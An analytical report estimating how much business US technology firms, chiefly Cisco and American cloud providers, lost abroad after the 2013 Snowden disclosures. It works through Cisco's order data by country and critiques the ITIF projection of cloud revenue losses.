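# Estimated commercial losses to US technology firms after the Snowden disclosures

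## What was disclosed in 2013 and what counts as a lost sale

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and passed to journalists. Some showed how American intelligence agencies obtained foreigners' emails, calls and files through American internet companies. Over the following year journalists also published details of the NSA's tools for breaking into commercial hardware, and reported that the agency opened shipments of network equipment bound for customers abroad. American technology firms sell a great deal outside the United States, and analysts soon estimated how much of that business they would lose. The published estimates range from about $20 billion to $180 billion.

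Some policymakers want the AI chips that the United States exports to have governance features, which let an authority check or limit where or how a chip is used. Nobody knows how foreign buyers would react, but the sales record after the 2013 disclosures is one of the few precedents.

### The disclosures and their dates

PRISM is the programme under which US agencies obtained users' data from American internet companies. On 7 June 2013 Gellman and Poitras reported in the Washington Post (*Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo deny giving NSA direct access to servers*) that the NSA and the FBI were tapping directly into the central servers of nine of these companies. The ABA Journal, in *US also collects Internet data*, named them: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. Many of the companies quickly denied taking part, and an Apple spokesperson said Apple had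 never heard of the programme.

The Director of National Intelligence confirmed that PRISM existed on 8 June, in a fact sheet reproduced in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013). He disputed the account that the government took data from company servers on its own, and said that providers handed it over knowingly, under a written directive. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, gave a fuller description a year later in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). It explained that the government sends a provider a "selector", such as a target's email address, and the provider must then hand over the communications sent to or from that address. The law allows the agencies to target only non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. A special court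 approves the general procedures but not each target.

The dispute over "direct" access probably mattered less to a foreign company choosing where to keep its data than it did to the US technology firms. Either way, the law allowed the agencies to target foreign customers and required the supplier to comply.

On 29 and 30 December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an NSA catalogue of tools for commercial hardware, with pages dating from 2008 and 2009. Analysts usually count it among the Snowden disclosures, although nobody has established who leaked it. According to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*, the catalogue offered malicious software and hardware for equipment from Cisco, Dell, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and the Chinese firm Huawei, and the agency could also put spyware on hard drives from Western Digital, Seagate and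 Samsung. Cisco, the largest American maker of network equipment, opened an investigation and said it did not work with any government to weaken its products or to build in backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device that its owner has not authorised.

On 12 May 2014, the Guardian ran an extract from journalist Glenn Greenwald's new book, *No Place to Hide*, about interdiction, the practice of intercepting equipment in shipment to install surveillance tools before it reaches the buyer (Silicon UK, *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*). The evidence was an item in an internal NSA newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), in which the head of one of the agency's departments described the steps. Staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets and took them to a secret location. They installed a "beacon", an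 implant that later contacts the NSA, then repacked the device and sent it on. One beacon called back after several months and gave the agency access to the surrounding network. The official ranked these operations among the unit's most productive but did not give the number of shipments.

### Data held by companies, and hardware

PRISM concerned data that service companies held, while the catalogue and the interdiction account concerned hardware. This difference affects which firms stood to lose sales, and why.

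Customers of email services and cloud services (which rent out computing and storage over the internet) faced legal exposure if their supplier was American. Moving to a European supplier would reduce that exposure, though perhaps by less than they hoped. Castro (2013) pointed out in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* that most developed countries have treaties through which they can obtain data held abroad, and that German law lets intelligence officials monitor telecommunications without a court order.

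Hardware could be tampered with without the maker's knowledge. The newsletter describes tampering with shipments to particular targets, so most buyers of Cisco routers were never at risk from it. But a buyer could not easily tell whether its own router had been tampered with. Switching brands did not clearly solve the problem either, because the catalogue also listed tools for Huawei's firewalls.

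The dates also limit which disclosure can explain which result. Cisco reported in November 2013 that its orders from China had fallen 18% in a year. The catalogue appeared weeks later and the interdiction account six months later, so neither could have caused that fall. The cloud forecasts of August 2013 were responses to PRISM and cannot be tested against router sales.

### Defining and calculating a loss

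A loss is the difference between the sales a firm would have made without the disclosures (the counterfactual) and the sales it actually made. Accounts record actual sales, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate of a loss includes an estimate of the counterfactual, even if the analyst doesn't state it.

Forecasts for a whole market usually apply the definition to market shares. Each year's loss is the size of the foreign market multiplied by the fall in American firms' share of it, and the total is the sum over the years:

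**Loss = M₁ × (c₁ − a₁) + M₂ × (c₂ − a₂) + … + Mₙ × (cₙ − aₙ)**

Here M is the size of the foreign market in a given year, c is the share American firms would have held without the disclosures, and a is their actual share. An analyst forecasting the loss has to predict all three. Castro used this method for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, to forecast $21.5 billion to $35 billion in lost cloud revenue.

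An invented market shows how the formula behaves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign market | $100bn | $120bn | $150bn |
| US share without the disclosures | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| US share with the disclosures | 58% | 53% | 47% |
| US sales without the disclosures | $60.0bn | $69.6bn | $82.5bn |
| US sales with the disclosures | $58.0bn | $63.6bn | $70.5bn |
| Loss | $2.0bn | $6.0bn | $12.0bn |

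The three-year loss is $20 billion, even though American sales rise every year, from $58 billion to $70.5 billion. A firm may therefore have lost sales even if its revenue grew.

In this example, the US share would have slipped from 60% to 55% even without the disclosures, as foreign competitors caught up. An analyst who assumed a steady 60% would estimate a loss of $29.9 billion, which is 50% too high because it includes sales lost to ordinary competition. Most of the total also falls in the final year, which is the hardest to predict. Percentage points of market share are easy to confuse with the percentage of sales lost. In that final year, the US share is 8 percentage points below the expected 55%, but American firms lose about 14.5% of the sales they would otherwise have made (8 divided by 55).

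The formula treats the size of the foreign market as fixed, so it leaves out customers who react to the news by not moving to the cloud at all. It also leaves out discounts that a distrusted supplier has to offer to keep a contract, unless the analyst measures share by revenue and allows for lower prices.

### Why a fall in sales is not yet a loss from distrust

Sales fall for many reasons, several of which were present in 2013. In an economic slowdown, customers postpone purchases even from suppliers they trust. Customers also often delay buying from a firm when they expect it to release a new model. Exchange rates can lower reported sales even when customers buy just as much. If the Brazilian real loses 10% against the dollar, the same sales in reais bring in 10% fewer dollars.

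The effects of industrial policy are harder to separate from those of distrust, because governments that wanted to build up domestic suppliers could now cite surveillance as a reason. Many had begun building them up before the disclosures. Castro records that France had already put €135 million into a joint cloud venture, and that in 2012 the European Commission described its cloud strategy as a way to compete better against the United States. China had been investing in its own technology industry since the early 1990s, according to the Brookings Institution op-ed *NSA Revelations Have Irreparably Hurt U.S. Corporations in China*.

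Retaliation is the remaining rival cause. In the first half of 2013 the US government publicly accused China of hacking American companies, and President Obama planned to press the matter at a summit in June. According to the Brookings op-ed, Chinese official media began a campaign against eight American firms after the summit and singled out Cisco as the worst. If a state-owned bank then cancelled a Cisco order because officials disapproved of Cisco, the order would count as a loss from the disclosures, provided the campaign would not have happened without Snowden. It would not necessarily count as a market penalty, which covers only sales lost because buyers distrust the product. The distinction matters for later products because better security might win back a worried buyer but would do little about an official instruction.

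The same op-ed reports that business grew in the third quarter of 2013 at Juniper, which competes with Cisco in networking, and at the storage maker EMC. This growth fits a campaign against named firms better than general distrust of American equipment, though it could equally reflect better products.

The counterfactual should also include distrust that existed before the disclosures. Human Rights Watch, in *How the NSA Scandal Hurts the Economy*, cited a 2011 European Union survey in which only 22% of people trusted email, social networking and search companies with their data. In the same year, the British defence company BAE Systems stopped using Microsoft's cloud services after Microsoft acknowledged that the US government could obtain European customers' data. A company that made a similar decision in 2014 might have done so without the disclosures.

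### Orders, revenue and profit

Estimates of the damage often mix orders, revenue and profit. Orders are the purchases that customers commit to in a period. Revenue is what the firm records from sales, usually when it delivers, and profit is what remains of revenue after costs. If a customer orders $10 million of routers in March for delivery in July, the firm counts the sale in orders in March and in revenue in July. If the customer cancels in May, the order never becomes revenue. If the routers would have cost $6 million to make and deliver, the cancellation loses the firm $10 million of revenue but only $4 million of profit.

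Orders react to news sooner than revenue does, and a drop in one quarter's orders may partly reverse before it shows up in revenue. The Brookings op-ed lists Cisco's 18% fall in Chinese orders alongside a 22% fall in IBM's Chinese revenue and a 4% fall in IBM's overall profit. Readers cannot rank these figures or add them up, because they measure orders, revenue and profit, and the profit figure covers IBM's business worldwide.

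### Four kinds of evidence

Forecasts estimate how large the loss would be if certain assumptions held. They are useful for showing which assumptions matter, but they are not observations, however often they are repeated. The research firm Forrester was explicit about its assumption in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, which put the possible cost as high as $180 billion if customers worry more about government spying than they value the benefits of the cloud.

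In June and July 2013 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed its members about the leaks. Castro reports that 10% of those outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56% said they would be less likely to use one. This is decent evidence that the news alarmed people in the industry, but little evidence of how much revenue American providers lost. Ten per cent of respondents need not account for 10% of spending, and a cancelled project might have been a small trial. Telling a surveyor that one is "less likely" to buy American is also much easier than moving a company's data to another supplier, which is expensive.

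Company statements can reveal things that outsiders have no other way to learn, such as the reason a customer gave for leaving, but their exact wording needs checking. On 15 May 2014 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama about the interdiction reports. AFP reported in *Cisco chief writes to Obama to decry NSA activities* (2014) that he complained that the NSA's practices were harming American firms' business overseas. Scuiletti reported in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (2014) that Chambers wrote only that the allegations would affect global sales if they were true. Cisco's general counsel wrote that month that such interference undermined confidence in the industry, but gave no sales figure.

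A company that wants new limits on surveillance also has reason to stress the damage, and one explaining poor results to shareholders may prefer to blame an outside cause rather than a weak product. Foreign rivals have reason to advertise their gains. Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, claimed that its revenue rose 45% in the month after the PRISM reports, which Castro cites as a sign that customers were leaving American providers. Nobody can convert that percentage into an American loss without knowing Artmotion's starting revenue and how many of its customers came from American firms.

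Of the four, only measured outcomes, such as reported orders, revenue and market shares, record what buyers as a group did. They still combine the effects of every cause, so the analyst needs to compare them with the firm's own earlier trend, its sales in countries where the disclosures caused less anger, or the results of competitors that the disclosures did not affect. Timing complicates the comparison, because a customer with a three-year contract may not act on its distrust until the contract ends.

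Comparisons with competitors can also overstate losses, because competitors may gain the sales that US firms lose. Suppose an American and a European supplier would each have sold $100 million, and the disclosures move $10 million of business from the American firm to the European one. The American firm ends up with $90 million and the European firm with $110 million. An analyst who uses the European firm's sales to estimate what the American firm would have sold will report a loss of $20 million, twice the true figure.

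## Cisco's orders in China and other emerging markets

Cisco's quarterly results are a good place to look for lost hardware sales because the company reported its orders by country. On each quarter's earnings call, executives told investors how much product orders had changed from a year earlier, usually singling out China and a few other emerging markets. Cisco's *Q3 2013 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) records a call on 15 May 2013, three weeks before the first PRISM reports. Orders from emerging markets had grown by 13% in the latest quarter, after 6% growth the quarter before.

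The table gives the figures from that call and the next six. Cisco's financial year ends in July, so the first quarter of fiscal 2014 ran from August to October 2013.

| Quarter | China | Brazil | Russia | India | Mexico | All emerging markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2013 | +8% | +14% | +16% | +29% | +4% | +13% |
| May–Jul 2013 | −6% | about 0% | about 0% | +19% | +10% or more | +8% |
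| Aug–Oct 2013 | −18% | −25% | −30% | −18% | −18% | −12% |
| Nov 2013–Jan 2014 | −8% | – | – | – | – | −3% |
| Feb–Apr 2014 | −8% | −27% | −28% | −1% | −3% | −7% |
| May–Jul 2014 | −23% | −13% | −30% | +18% | – | −9% |
| Aug–Oct 2014 | −33% | – | – | +6% | – | −6% |

A dash means that John Chambers, the chief executive, gave no separate figure in his prepared remarks. He reported that orders from the five countries together fell 10% in the quarter from November 2013 to January 2014 and 12% in the quarter from August to October 2014.

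The disclosures began about halfway through the May to July quarter of 2013. China was the only one of the five countries where Cisco's orders fell in that quarter, but by the autumn orders were falling fast in all five. By the spring of 2014 they had roughly stabilised in India and Mexico but not in Brazil or Russia, and the decline in China later worsened.

Each figure compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so successive falls compound. Chinese orders fell 18% in August to October 2013 and then by a third over the following year, leaving them about 45% below their autumn 2012 level. By the same calculation, orders were down 13% in India and 17% in emerging markets as a whole.

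Cisco's orders in China had not recovered by early 2015. The Register (2015) reported that Chambers still spoke of challenges there on the February call, while India had grown by 11% and Mexico by 21%. That November, in *Cisco Feels the Pain of a Weakened China Economy*, Vanian (2015) described Cisco as worried about Chinese demand even as its total revenue grew by 4%. It is unclear whether Chinese orders returned to growth before fiscal 2016 ended.

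### The call of 13 November 2013

Most claims that spying hurt Cisco go back to one earnings call, on which Frank Calderoni, the finance chief, forecast that revenue in the coming quarter would be 8% to 10% lower than a year earlier (*Q1 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). The first analyst to speak said he had looked back to 2000 and found nothing as weak outside the financial crisis.

Chambers had already given three reasons before anyone mentioned the NSA. The first was emerging markets, which made up a little over 20% of Cisco's product business. Their orders had gone from 13% growth to a 12% fall in two quarters, and he estimated that this took four to five percentage points off the company's growth. All ten of the largest emerging markets had missed their forecasts.

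Chambers also blamed service providers, the telephone and cable companies that buy Cisco's largest routers. Their orders fell 13%, partly because Cisco was turning down low-profit deals for television set-top boxes. These boxes were about a fifth of Cisco's service-provider business, and orders for them fell by about 20%, which accounts for about four of the 13 percentage points. He also admitted that Cisco had lost market share in cheaper routers at the edge of providers' networks.

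The remaining reason was that Cisco had just launched large new routers and switches, and customers were testing them before committing while holding back on the older models. The US government shutdown in October cost Cisco about $50 million in federal business, and Chambers thought it had also made executives elsewhere more cautious.

Together these left orders $600 million to $700 million short of what Cisco had expected. Most of the shortfall came in the last weeks of the quarter. About 70% of Cisco's product revenue each quarter depends on orders placed in that quarter, and much of the rest comes from the backlog of earlier orders. The missing orders therefore left a thin backlog for the next quarter, and Cisco assumed that new orders would stay weak too. Chambers put the combined effect at $1.2 billion.

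Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Barclays, then asked whether customers abroad were thinking twice about American brands because of the NSA. He pointed out that Russia had fallen even further than China. Chambers replied that the issue was having an impact in China, but he called its effect on emerging markets as a whole "fairly nominal" and attributed their decline to slower decisions and weaker economies. Rob Lloyd, who ran development and sales, said that it was "not having material impact" but was making customers pause and rethink, and that the results reflected this. Lloyd's statements are compatible because, to investors, "material" means large enough to affect a decision about the shares.

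Chambers could have blamed the NSA for Cisco's terrible forecast and mostly did not, which counts in favour of his account. But he also had a reason to play the issue down, because telling the world that foreign customers distrusted Cisco could have encouraged more of them to do so. He was less forthcoming about China than about anything else. When a Credit Suisse analyst asked how Cisco could fix a problem that seemed highly political, Chambers answered the other part of the question and did not return to China.

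### Spying and the revenue forecast

Some coverage made a much larger claim than Cisco had. Converge Digest wrote that Cisco's revenue would fall 8% to 10% because of lower demand in countries such as China, due to fallout from the NSA scandal. The same article then listed the three explanations Cisco had actually given.

China was too small a market to account for the whole forecast fall in Cisco's revenue. Chambers said on the August call that China brought in less than 5% of total revenue (*Q4 2013 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). Cisco's entire Chinese business was therefore worth about $600 million a quarter at most, while the forecast fall was roughly $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion for the quarter.

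Cisco's orders also fell in the United States, where service providers ordered 10% less in the same quarter. Fear of American surveillance of foreigners does not explain that decline, because these customers were American phone companies.

Cisco's later results also count against the headlines. *思科 (CSCO) 2014 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a bilingual transcript of the February 2014 call, confirms that revenue fell 8%, at the better end of the forecast. The decline narrowed to 5% in February to April 2014, and revenue was flat in May to July. In August to October, revenue grew by 1% to give Cisco its strongest fiscal first quarter ever, even though Chinese orders fell by a third. If distrust in China had caused the slump, revenue should not have recovered while Chinese orders were getting worse.

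In December 2013, Cisco cut its target for annual growth over the next three to five years from 5–7% to 3–6%. According to CRN's *Cisco Profit, Sales See Big Drop In Q2*, Cisco attributed the cut to the same weak parts of its business that Chambers had listed in November.

### A ceiling on the loss in China

Cisco never published an estimate of what distrust cost it in China, but its revenue figures show how large the cost could have been. Cisco's revenue in fiscal 2013 was $48.6 billion, and China's share was under 5%. Chinese sales were therefore less than $2.43 billion that year, or less than about $608 million a quarter if spread evenly.

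The next table applies the reported changes in orders to that amount. One column shows the fall from a year earlier. The other shows the gap between actual orders and what they would have been if Cisco's orders in China had kept growing at 8% a year, the rate in the last full quarter before the disclosures.

| Quarter | Change in Chinese orders | Fall from a year earlier | Gap from 8% annual growth |
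|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2013 | −18% | $109m | $158m |
| Nov 2013–Jan 2014 | −8% | $49m | $97m |
| Feb–Apr 2014 | −8% | $49m | $97m |
| May–Jul 2014 | −23% | $140m | $286m |
| **Fiscal 2014** | | **about $350m** | **about $640m** |
| Aug–Oct 2014 | −33% | $164m | $375m |

The gap for May to July 2014 is large because orders had already fallen 6% a year earlier, just as the disclosures began. The calculation counts that fall as a loss too.

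On these assumptions, distrust in China cost Cisco at most about $640 million in fiscal 2014, or 1.3% of the previous year's revenue. Cisco's total revenue fell by $1.5 billion that year from all causes (Cisco, 2014). If the gap had stayed as wide as it was in August to October 2014 for a full year, it would have totaled about $1.5 billion.

The true cost was almost certainly lower. The calculation uses 5% for China's share of revenue, but the actual share was smaller. It applies percentage changes in product orders to revenue that includes services, which made up 22% of Cisco's total and usually fared better. Revenue can also rise while orders fall, as in May to July 2014, when Cisco's product orders from Asia-Pacific, Japan and China dropped 7% but its revenue from the region rose 1%. Above all, the calculation counts every lost order as a result of distrust, including those lost to a slower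 economy, local competitors or official retaliation.

Comparing China with emerging markets as a whole removes some of those other causes. Over fiscal 2014, orders fell by an average of 14% in China and 8% in emerging markets, a difference worth about $160 million. This slightly understates the decline specific to China, because the emerging-market average includes China. The difference grew to about $170 million in the August to October 2014 quarter alone.

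The shortfall of $600 million to $700 million in the autumn of 2013 gives another upper limit for the possible damage. Even measured against 8% growth, China accounts for about a quarter of the shortfall. But the shortfall may leave out some losses, because Cisco set its expectations in August 2013, two months after the PRISM reports, and could already have allowed for some customers who had turned away by then.

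Chambers could also have been wrong to call the effect outside China nominal. Cisco's emerging-market product business was worth roughly $7.6 billion a year, and its orders fell by about $600 million over fiscal 2014. If orders had kept growing at 13% instead, they would have been about $1.6 billion higher than they were. Cisco could have lost more than that in emerging markets that year only if orders would have grown even faster without the disclosures.

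### How much of the Chinese fall was distrust

Cisco was already having trouble in China before the Snowden disclosures. On the earnings call of 15 May 2013, Chambers described the challenges there as "largely Cisco specific", connected them with the business environment, and expected them to last for several more quarters. The trouble was not yet severe, since Chinese orders still grew by 8% in the quarter he was describing. But some of the later weakness would have occurred without the disclosures, so a baseline forecast of steady 8% growth is optimistic.

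The comparison with India is evidence against blaming the NSA for the whole fall in Chinese orders. Both countries' orders fell 18% in August to October 2013, but India's had been growing much faster in the spring. Between the spring and the autumn, growth in orders dropped by 47 percentage points in India, 46 in Russia, 39 in Brazil, 26 in China and 22 in Mexico. The slowdown in China was the second smallest of the five, although its government was the most openly hostile to American suppliers.

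Indian buyers may also have distrusted American equipment, but their orders were growing by 18% again by the summer of 2014, though nothing had happened in the meantime to restore trust in the NSA. In Cisco's *Q4 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), Chambers credited the mood in India to the new prime minister, Narendra Modi, and said he would bet on the country over any other emerging market.

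Germany is also a useful check, because anger at the NSA was high there while the economy was fairly healthy. Cisco's German orders grew by 5% in February to April 2014, 16% in the next quarter and 6% in the quarter after that. German customers evidently kept buying American routers despite the anger. This is consistent with how expensive it is for a company to switch suppliers once it has built its network on one supplier's equipment and trained its staff to run it.

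Cisco reported the fall in orders in November 2013, before the catalogue and the interdiction reports came out. Chinese buyers had already had one warning about network equipment in June, when Snowden told the South China Morning Post that the NSA broke into large internet routers. They could also have concluded from PRISM that no American supplier was safe. But there was much less evidence in the autumn of 2013 that Cisco's own products were targets than there was later.

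Any general distrust of American network equipment should have hurt Juniper too, yet the Brookings op-ed reported that Juniper's business grew in the third quarter of 2013. This weakens the case that customers worldwide were avoiding American equipment, but it is little evidence about China, because the growth was for the whole company and Juniper could have lost sales in China and made them up elsewhere. Juniper may also have taken business from Cisco in countries where customers weren't worried about spying, since Cisco had admitted losing share in edge routers, which Juniper sells.

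The evidence is stronger that something specific to China was hurting Cisco by late 2014. Chambers had acknowledged an effect there while denying a major one elsewhere. In May 2013 he had described the problem as largely specific to Cisco, but by November he was saying that Cisco and its peers were working through difficult political dynamics. That change is what one would expect if a dispute with Cisco had spread to American suppliers in general.

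Cisco's orders in China later fell by 23% and then by 33%. The 23% fall is weaker evidence of a Snowden effect because orders from Asia's other emerging markets, excluding India, fell by 34% in the same quarter. The 33% fall is harder to attribute to a regional decline. Cisco's *Q1 2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) shows that orders in those other Asian markets fell by only 15% that quarter, while India's rose by 6%. A recession was not the reason either, since China's economy grew by about 7% in 2014.

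These larger falls followed the interdiction reports of May 2014, which gave Chinese buyers a direct reason to distrust Cisco's hardware. But a week later, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and relations between the two governments worsened. Beijing was also favouring domestic suppliers and dropped Cisco from a state purchasing list. Cisco's figures don't show how much of the decline came from distrust and how much from official pressure. In August 2014, Chambers spoke only of "economic and geopolitical challenges" in China and five other countries.

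The disclosures probably cost Cisco sales in China, and the losses probably grew during 2014. For fiscal 2014, the $160 million by which China did worse than emerging markets as a whole seems a more plausible estimate than the $640 million ceiling. Even that figure includes sales lost to retaliation and industrial policy, so the loss from buyers' own reactions to the disclosures may have been smaller.

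### Cisco's response to interdiction

Cisco held its next investor call on 14 May 2014, two days after the Guardian's report on interdiction. Neither the executives nor the analysts mentioned the NSA, according to Cisco's *Q3 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014). Chambers listed the 8% fall in China among the general difficulties of emerging markets.

The following day he sent President Obama his letter about the interdiction reports, in which he also asked for new standards of conduct for surveillance. The letter is consistent with the call, which covered a quarter that had ended in April, before the report appeared, while the letter was about sales that Cisco might lose in future. The letter gave no figure for losses, so it is poor evidence of how much business Cisco had already lost.

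Cisco also changed how it shipped some equipment. In March 2015 John Stewart, its chief security officer, told a company conference in Melbourne that Cisco would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to the buyer. This would make it harder for an agency to tell which box held a particular customer's router. Some customers collected their equipment from the distributor in person.

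The measure addresses the targeted interdiction that the NSA newsletter described. It would not reassure a customer who believed Cisco itself had built in a backdoor. Buyers also had to rely on Cisco's word, because a router sent by a roundabout route looks the same as one that someone has opened on the way. Stewart acknowledged that no precaution could guarantee equipment would arrive untouched.

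## The ITIF projection of $21.5 billion to $35 billion in lost cloud revenue

In August 2013, two months after the PRISM reports, ITIF published the first widely quoted estimate of the damage, Daniel Castro's forecast that American cloud providers might lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016. Cisco's results show what hardware buyers did after the disclosures, but Castro had almost no results to work from when he made his forecast.

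ITIF describes itself as a nonpartisan, nonprofit research institute, founded in 2006. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia among its current donors of more than $10,000 a year. That list doesn't show who paid for its work in 2013, but Bekker (2013), in *Calculating PRISM's Carnage*, noted that the organisation included executives from Microsoft, Cisco and HP. He called it a lobbying organisation and warned that lobbying groups almost always overestimate what government actions cost industry.

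Castro wanted the government to declassify more about PRISM and to let companies publish more about the requests they received. He did not ask it to end the programme. He also wanted international transparency rules, perhaps as part of the trade agreement then being negotiated between the United States and the European Union, so that customers could see what foreign suppliers disclosed to their own governments. CBS News' *NSA snooping could cost tech companies big bucks* reported that many large technology companies were also asking to disclose more. A large estimate of lost sales helped their case, which is a reason to check Castro's inputs carefully. He printed them in an appendix, which makes them easy to check.

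### The calculation

Castro started with forecasts of worldwide spending on public cloud services and subtracted spending in the United States, where he assumed American firms would lose nothing. For the rest of the world, he assumed they would have the following market shares with and without PRISM.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market outside the US | $75.9bn | $84.8bn | $113.9bn |
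| US firms' share without PRISM | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| US firms' revenue without PRISM | $64.5bn | $67.8bn | $85.4bn |
| Low case: share | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| Low case: revenue | $60.7bn | $61.5bn | $74.0bn |
| **Low case: loss** | **$3.8bn** | **$6.4bn** | **$11.4bn** |
| High case: share | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| High case: revenue | $60.7bn | $59.4bn | $62.6bn |
| **High case: loss** | **$3.8bn** | **$8.5bn** | **$22.8bn** |

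The yearly losses add up to $21.5 billion in the low case and $35.0 billion in the high case, apart from rounding. The 73% for 2015 is rounded from 72.5%, the figure that reproduces Castro's revenue. The gap in market share starts at 5 points in both cases, then widens to 7.5 and then 10 in the low case and doubles each year to 10 and then 20 in the high case.

The final year therefore accounts for 53% of the low total and 65% of the high one. Hacking, Distributed's *Cost of Surveilling the Cloud*, a favourable review from the same month, attributed the delay to the time cloud customers take to switch providers. This is a sensible assumption, but Castro made the two cases identical for 2014, so the first year's results could not have shown which was more accurate.

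Castro described the low case as a loss of "about 10 percent" of the foreign market, by which he meant 10 percentage points of market share. A fall from 75% to 65% would cost American firms about 13% of their expected foreign revenue in 2016, and the high case, a fall of 20 points, would cost them about 27%. Over all three years, the projected losses are 10% of their expected foreign revenue of $218 billion in the low case and 16% in the high case.

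American firms' foreign revenue still grows between 2014 and 2016 in both cases. In the low case it rises by 22%, compared with 32% without PRISM. In the high case it dips in 2015 but is 3% higher in 2016 than in 2014.

### The survey behind the 10 and 20 points

Castro's main evidence for the range was the Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider, 56% were less likely to use one, and 31% said the revelations had not affected their plans. SC Media reported that the survey had 222 respondents outside the United States, 138 of them in Europe, and that 207 answered this question. The 10% who had cancelled a project were therefore about 21 people.

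The survey's respondents chose themselves. The invitation, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Official CSA Snowden/NSA/Patriot Act Survey* (2013), asked people to fill in an online questionnaire through a public link. It sought members' opinions but did not limit the survey to them. The questionnaire was open at the height of the story, from 25 June to 9 July (*US tech firms losing business over PRISM*, 2013). The Cloud Security Alliance (2013) reported almost 500 responses and a membership of over 48,000, so only about 1% of members took part.

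People who were angry about the news, or whose employers were already reconsidering their suppliers, were probably more likely to respond. A random sample of 207 would have a margin of error of about four points on the 10% figure, but that calculation doesn't account for self-selection. The respondents also belonged to a cloud security industry body, so they were probably more alert to surveillance than the average buyer, and some may have had no say over what their employers bought. ITIF (2013) wrongly described the survey in its press release as a poll of "foreign consumers".

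Castro admitted that the data were "still thin". He wrote that American providers could reasonably expect to lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market, but did not explain how he had derived this range from the survey.

If 10% of American firms' foreign customers left, and those customers spent the average amount, the firms would lose 10% of their foreign revenue, or $8.5 billion in 2016. That equals 7.5 percentage points of market share, compared with a loss of 10 points, or $11.4 billion, in Castro's low case.

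The 20-point figure does not match any answer in the survey. It could be reached by assuming that everyone who had cancelled a project stopped buying from American providers, along with about three in ten of the "less likely" group. The low case requires only about one in 17 of that group. These proportions are not absurd, but applying them to the whole market assumes that the sample is typical of foreign buyers.

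Castro made a better argument for large losses only in passing. The cloud market was growing fast, so providers had to keep winning new customers to hold their share. By his figures, growth since 2014 would account for a third of foreign spending in 2016. A company choosing its first cloud supplier has no data to move and no contract to break, so even a mild preference against American firms could decide its choice. The 56% who said they were less likely to buy American may therefore matter more than the 10% who had cancelled something. The survey does not show how strong their preference was, or whether a lower price would have overcome it.

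Castro also reported that 36% of the Americans surveyed said the affair had made it harder for them to do business abroad. The other 64% said it had not, although they answered only a few weeks after the first reports.

### What the market totals included

Castro wrote that the "global enterprise public cloud computing market" would be worth $207 billion in 2016. The number comes from the research firm Gartner, whose definition of the market was much broader than this description suggests because it included advertising. In 2012, Gartner forecast that spending on public cloud services would reach $206.6 billion in 2016, with about 47% going to advertising. The share was similar in a forecast from early 2013, reported in APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*, in which advertising made up $310 billion of the $677 billion in spending expected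 from 2013 to 2016.

Castro did not subtract advertising revenue, although the case for a loss is much weaker there than for storage or software. A German retailer that advertises with Google is paying to reach Google's users, whom it would lose access to if it stopped. It doesn't have to entrust Google with its customer records. American firms could still lose advertising revenue if enough foreign users abandoned their websites, but the survey was about companies' use of cloud providers. Without advertising, Castro's range falls to about $11 billion to $19 billion, assuming advertising had the same share of the market abroad as worldwide.

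Applying Castro's percentages to a narrower forecast from another research firm, IDC, produces nearly the same loss, about $10 billion to $17 billion. IDC counted only IT services such as software, computing and storage, and expected spending on them to approach $100 billion in 2016, according to APMdigest's *Public IT Cloud Services Spending Will Approach $100 Billion in 2016*.

Castro may also have overestimated how much of the market was outside the United States. He took the split from a 2010 market report, which put 55% of spending abroad by 2016. In 2010, Gartner similarly expected the American share to fall from 60% in 2009 to 50% in 2014, but by 2012 it expected North America to account for 61% of growth between 2010 and 2016. If North America started with about 60% of the market and took about 60% of the growth, it would still have had about 60% in 2016, leaving about $83 billion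 for the rest of the world rather than $114 billion.

The totals for the three years also come from three different forecasts, made in 2010, 2012 and 2013, which is why Castro's figures show the world market growing by only 8% in 2015 and then by 29% in 2016. His figure for 2015 is $160 billion, but the newspaper story he cited for it had $180 billion in its headline. SiliconIndia's *Global Public Cloud Services Market To Exceed $180 Bn By 2015*, which has almost the same headline, gives both numbers. It also gives projected growth of 62% from $111 billion, so $180 billion is correct. Castro probably picked up the wrong figure, but the error lowers his totals by only about $1 billion.

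Castro's market forecasts were close overall, less than 10% too low for both 2015 and 2016. Gartner (2016) later put the 2015 market at $175.0 billion, and Gartner (2017) put the 2016 market at $219.6 billion. Advertising still made up 45% of the market in 2015 and 41% in 2016.

The table shows how much each of these choices changes the result. Each row uses Castro's market shares and his split between the United States and other countries unless otherwise noted.

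| Assumption changed | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| None (Castro's figures) | $21.5bn | $35.0bn |
| World market of $180bn in 2015 | $22bn | $36bn |
| Later estimates of the market's size | $23bn | $37bn |
| Only 40% of the market outside the US | $16bn | $26bn |
| Advertising excluded | $11bn | $19bn |
| Advertising excluded and only 40% outside the US | $9bn | $14bn |

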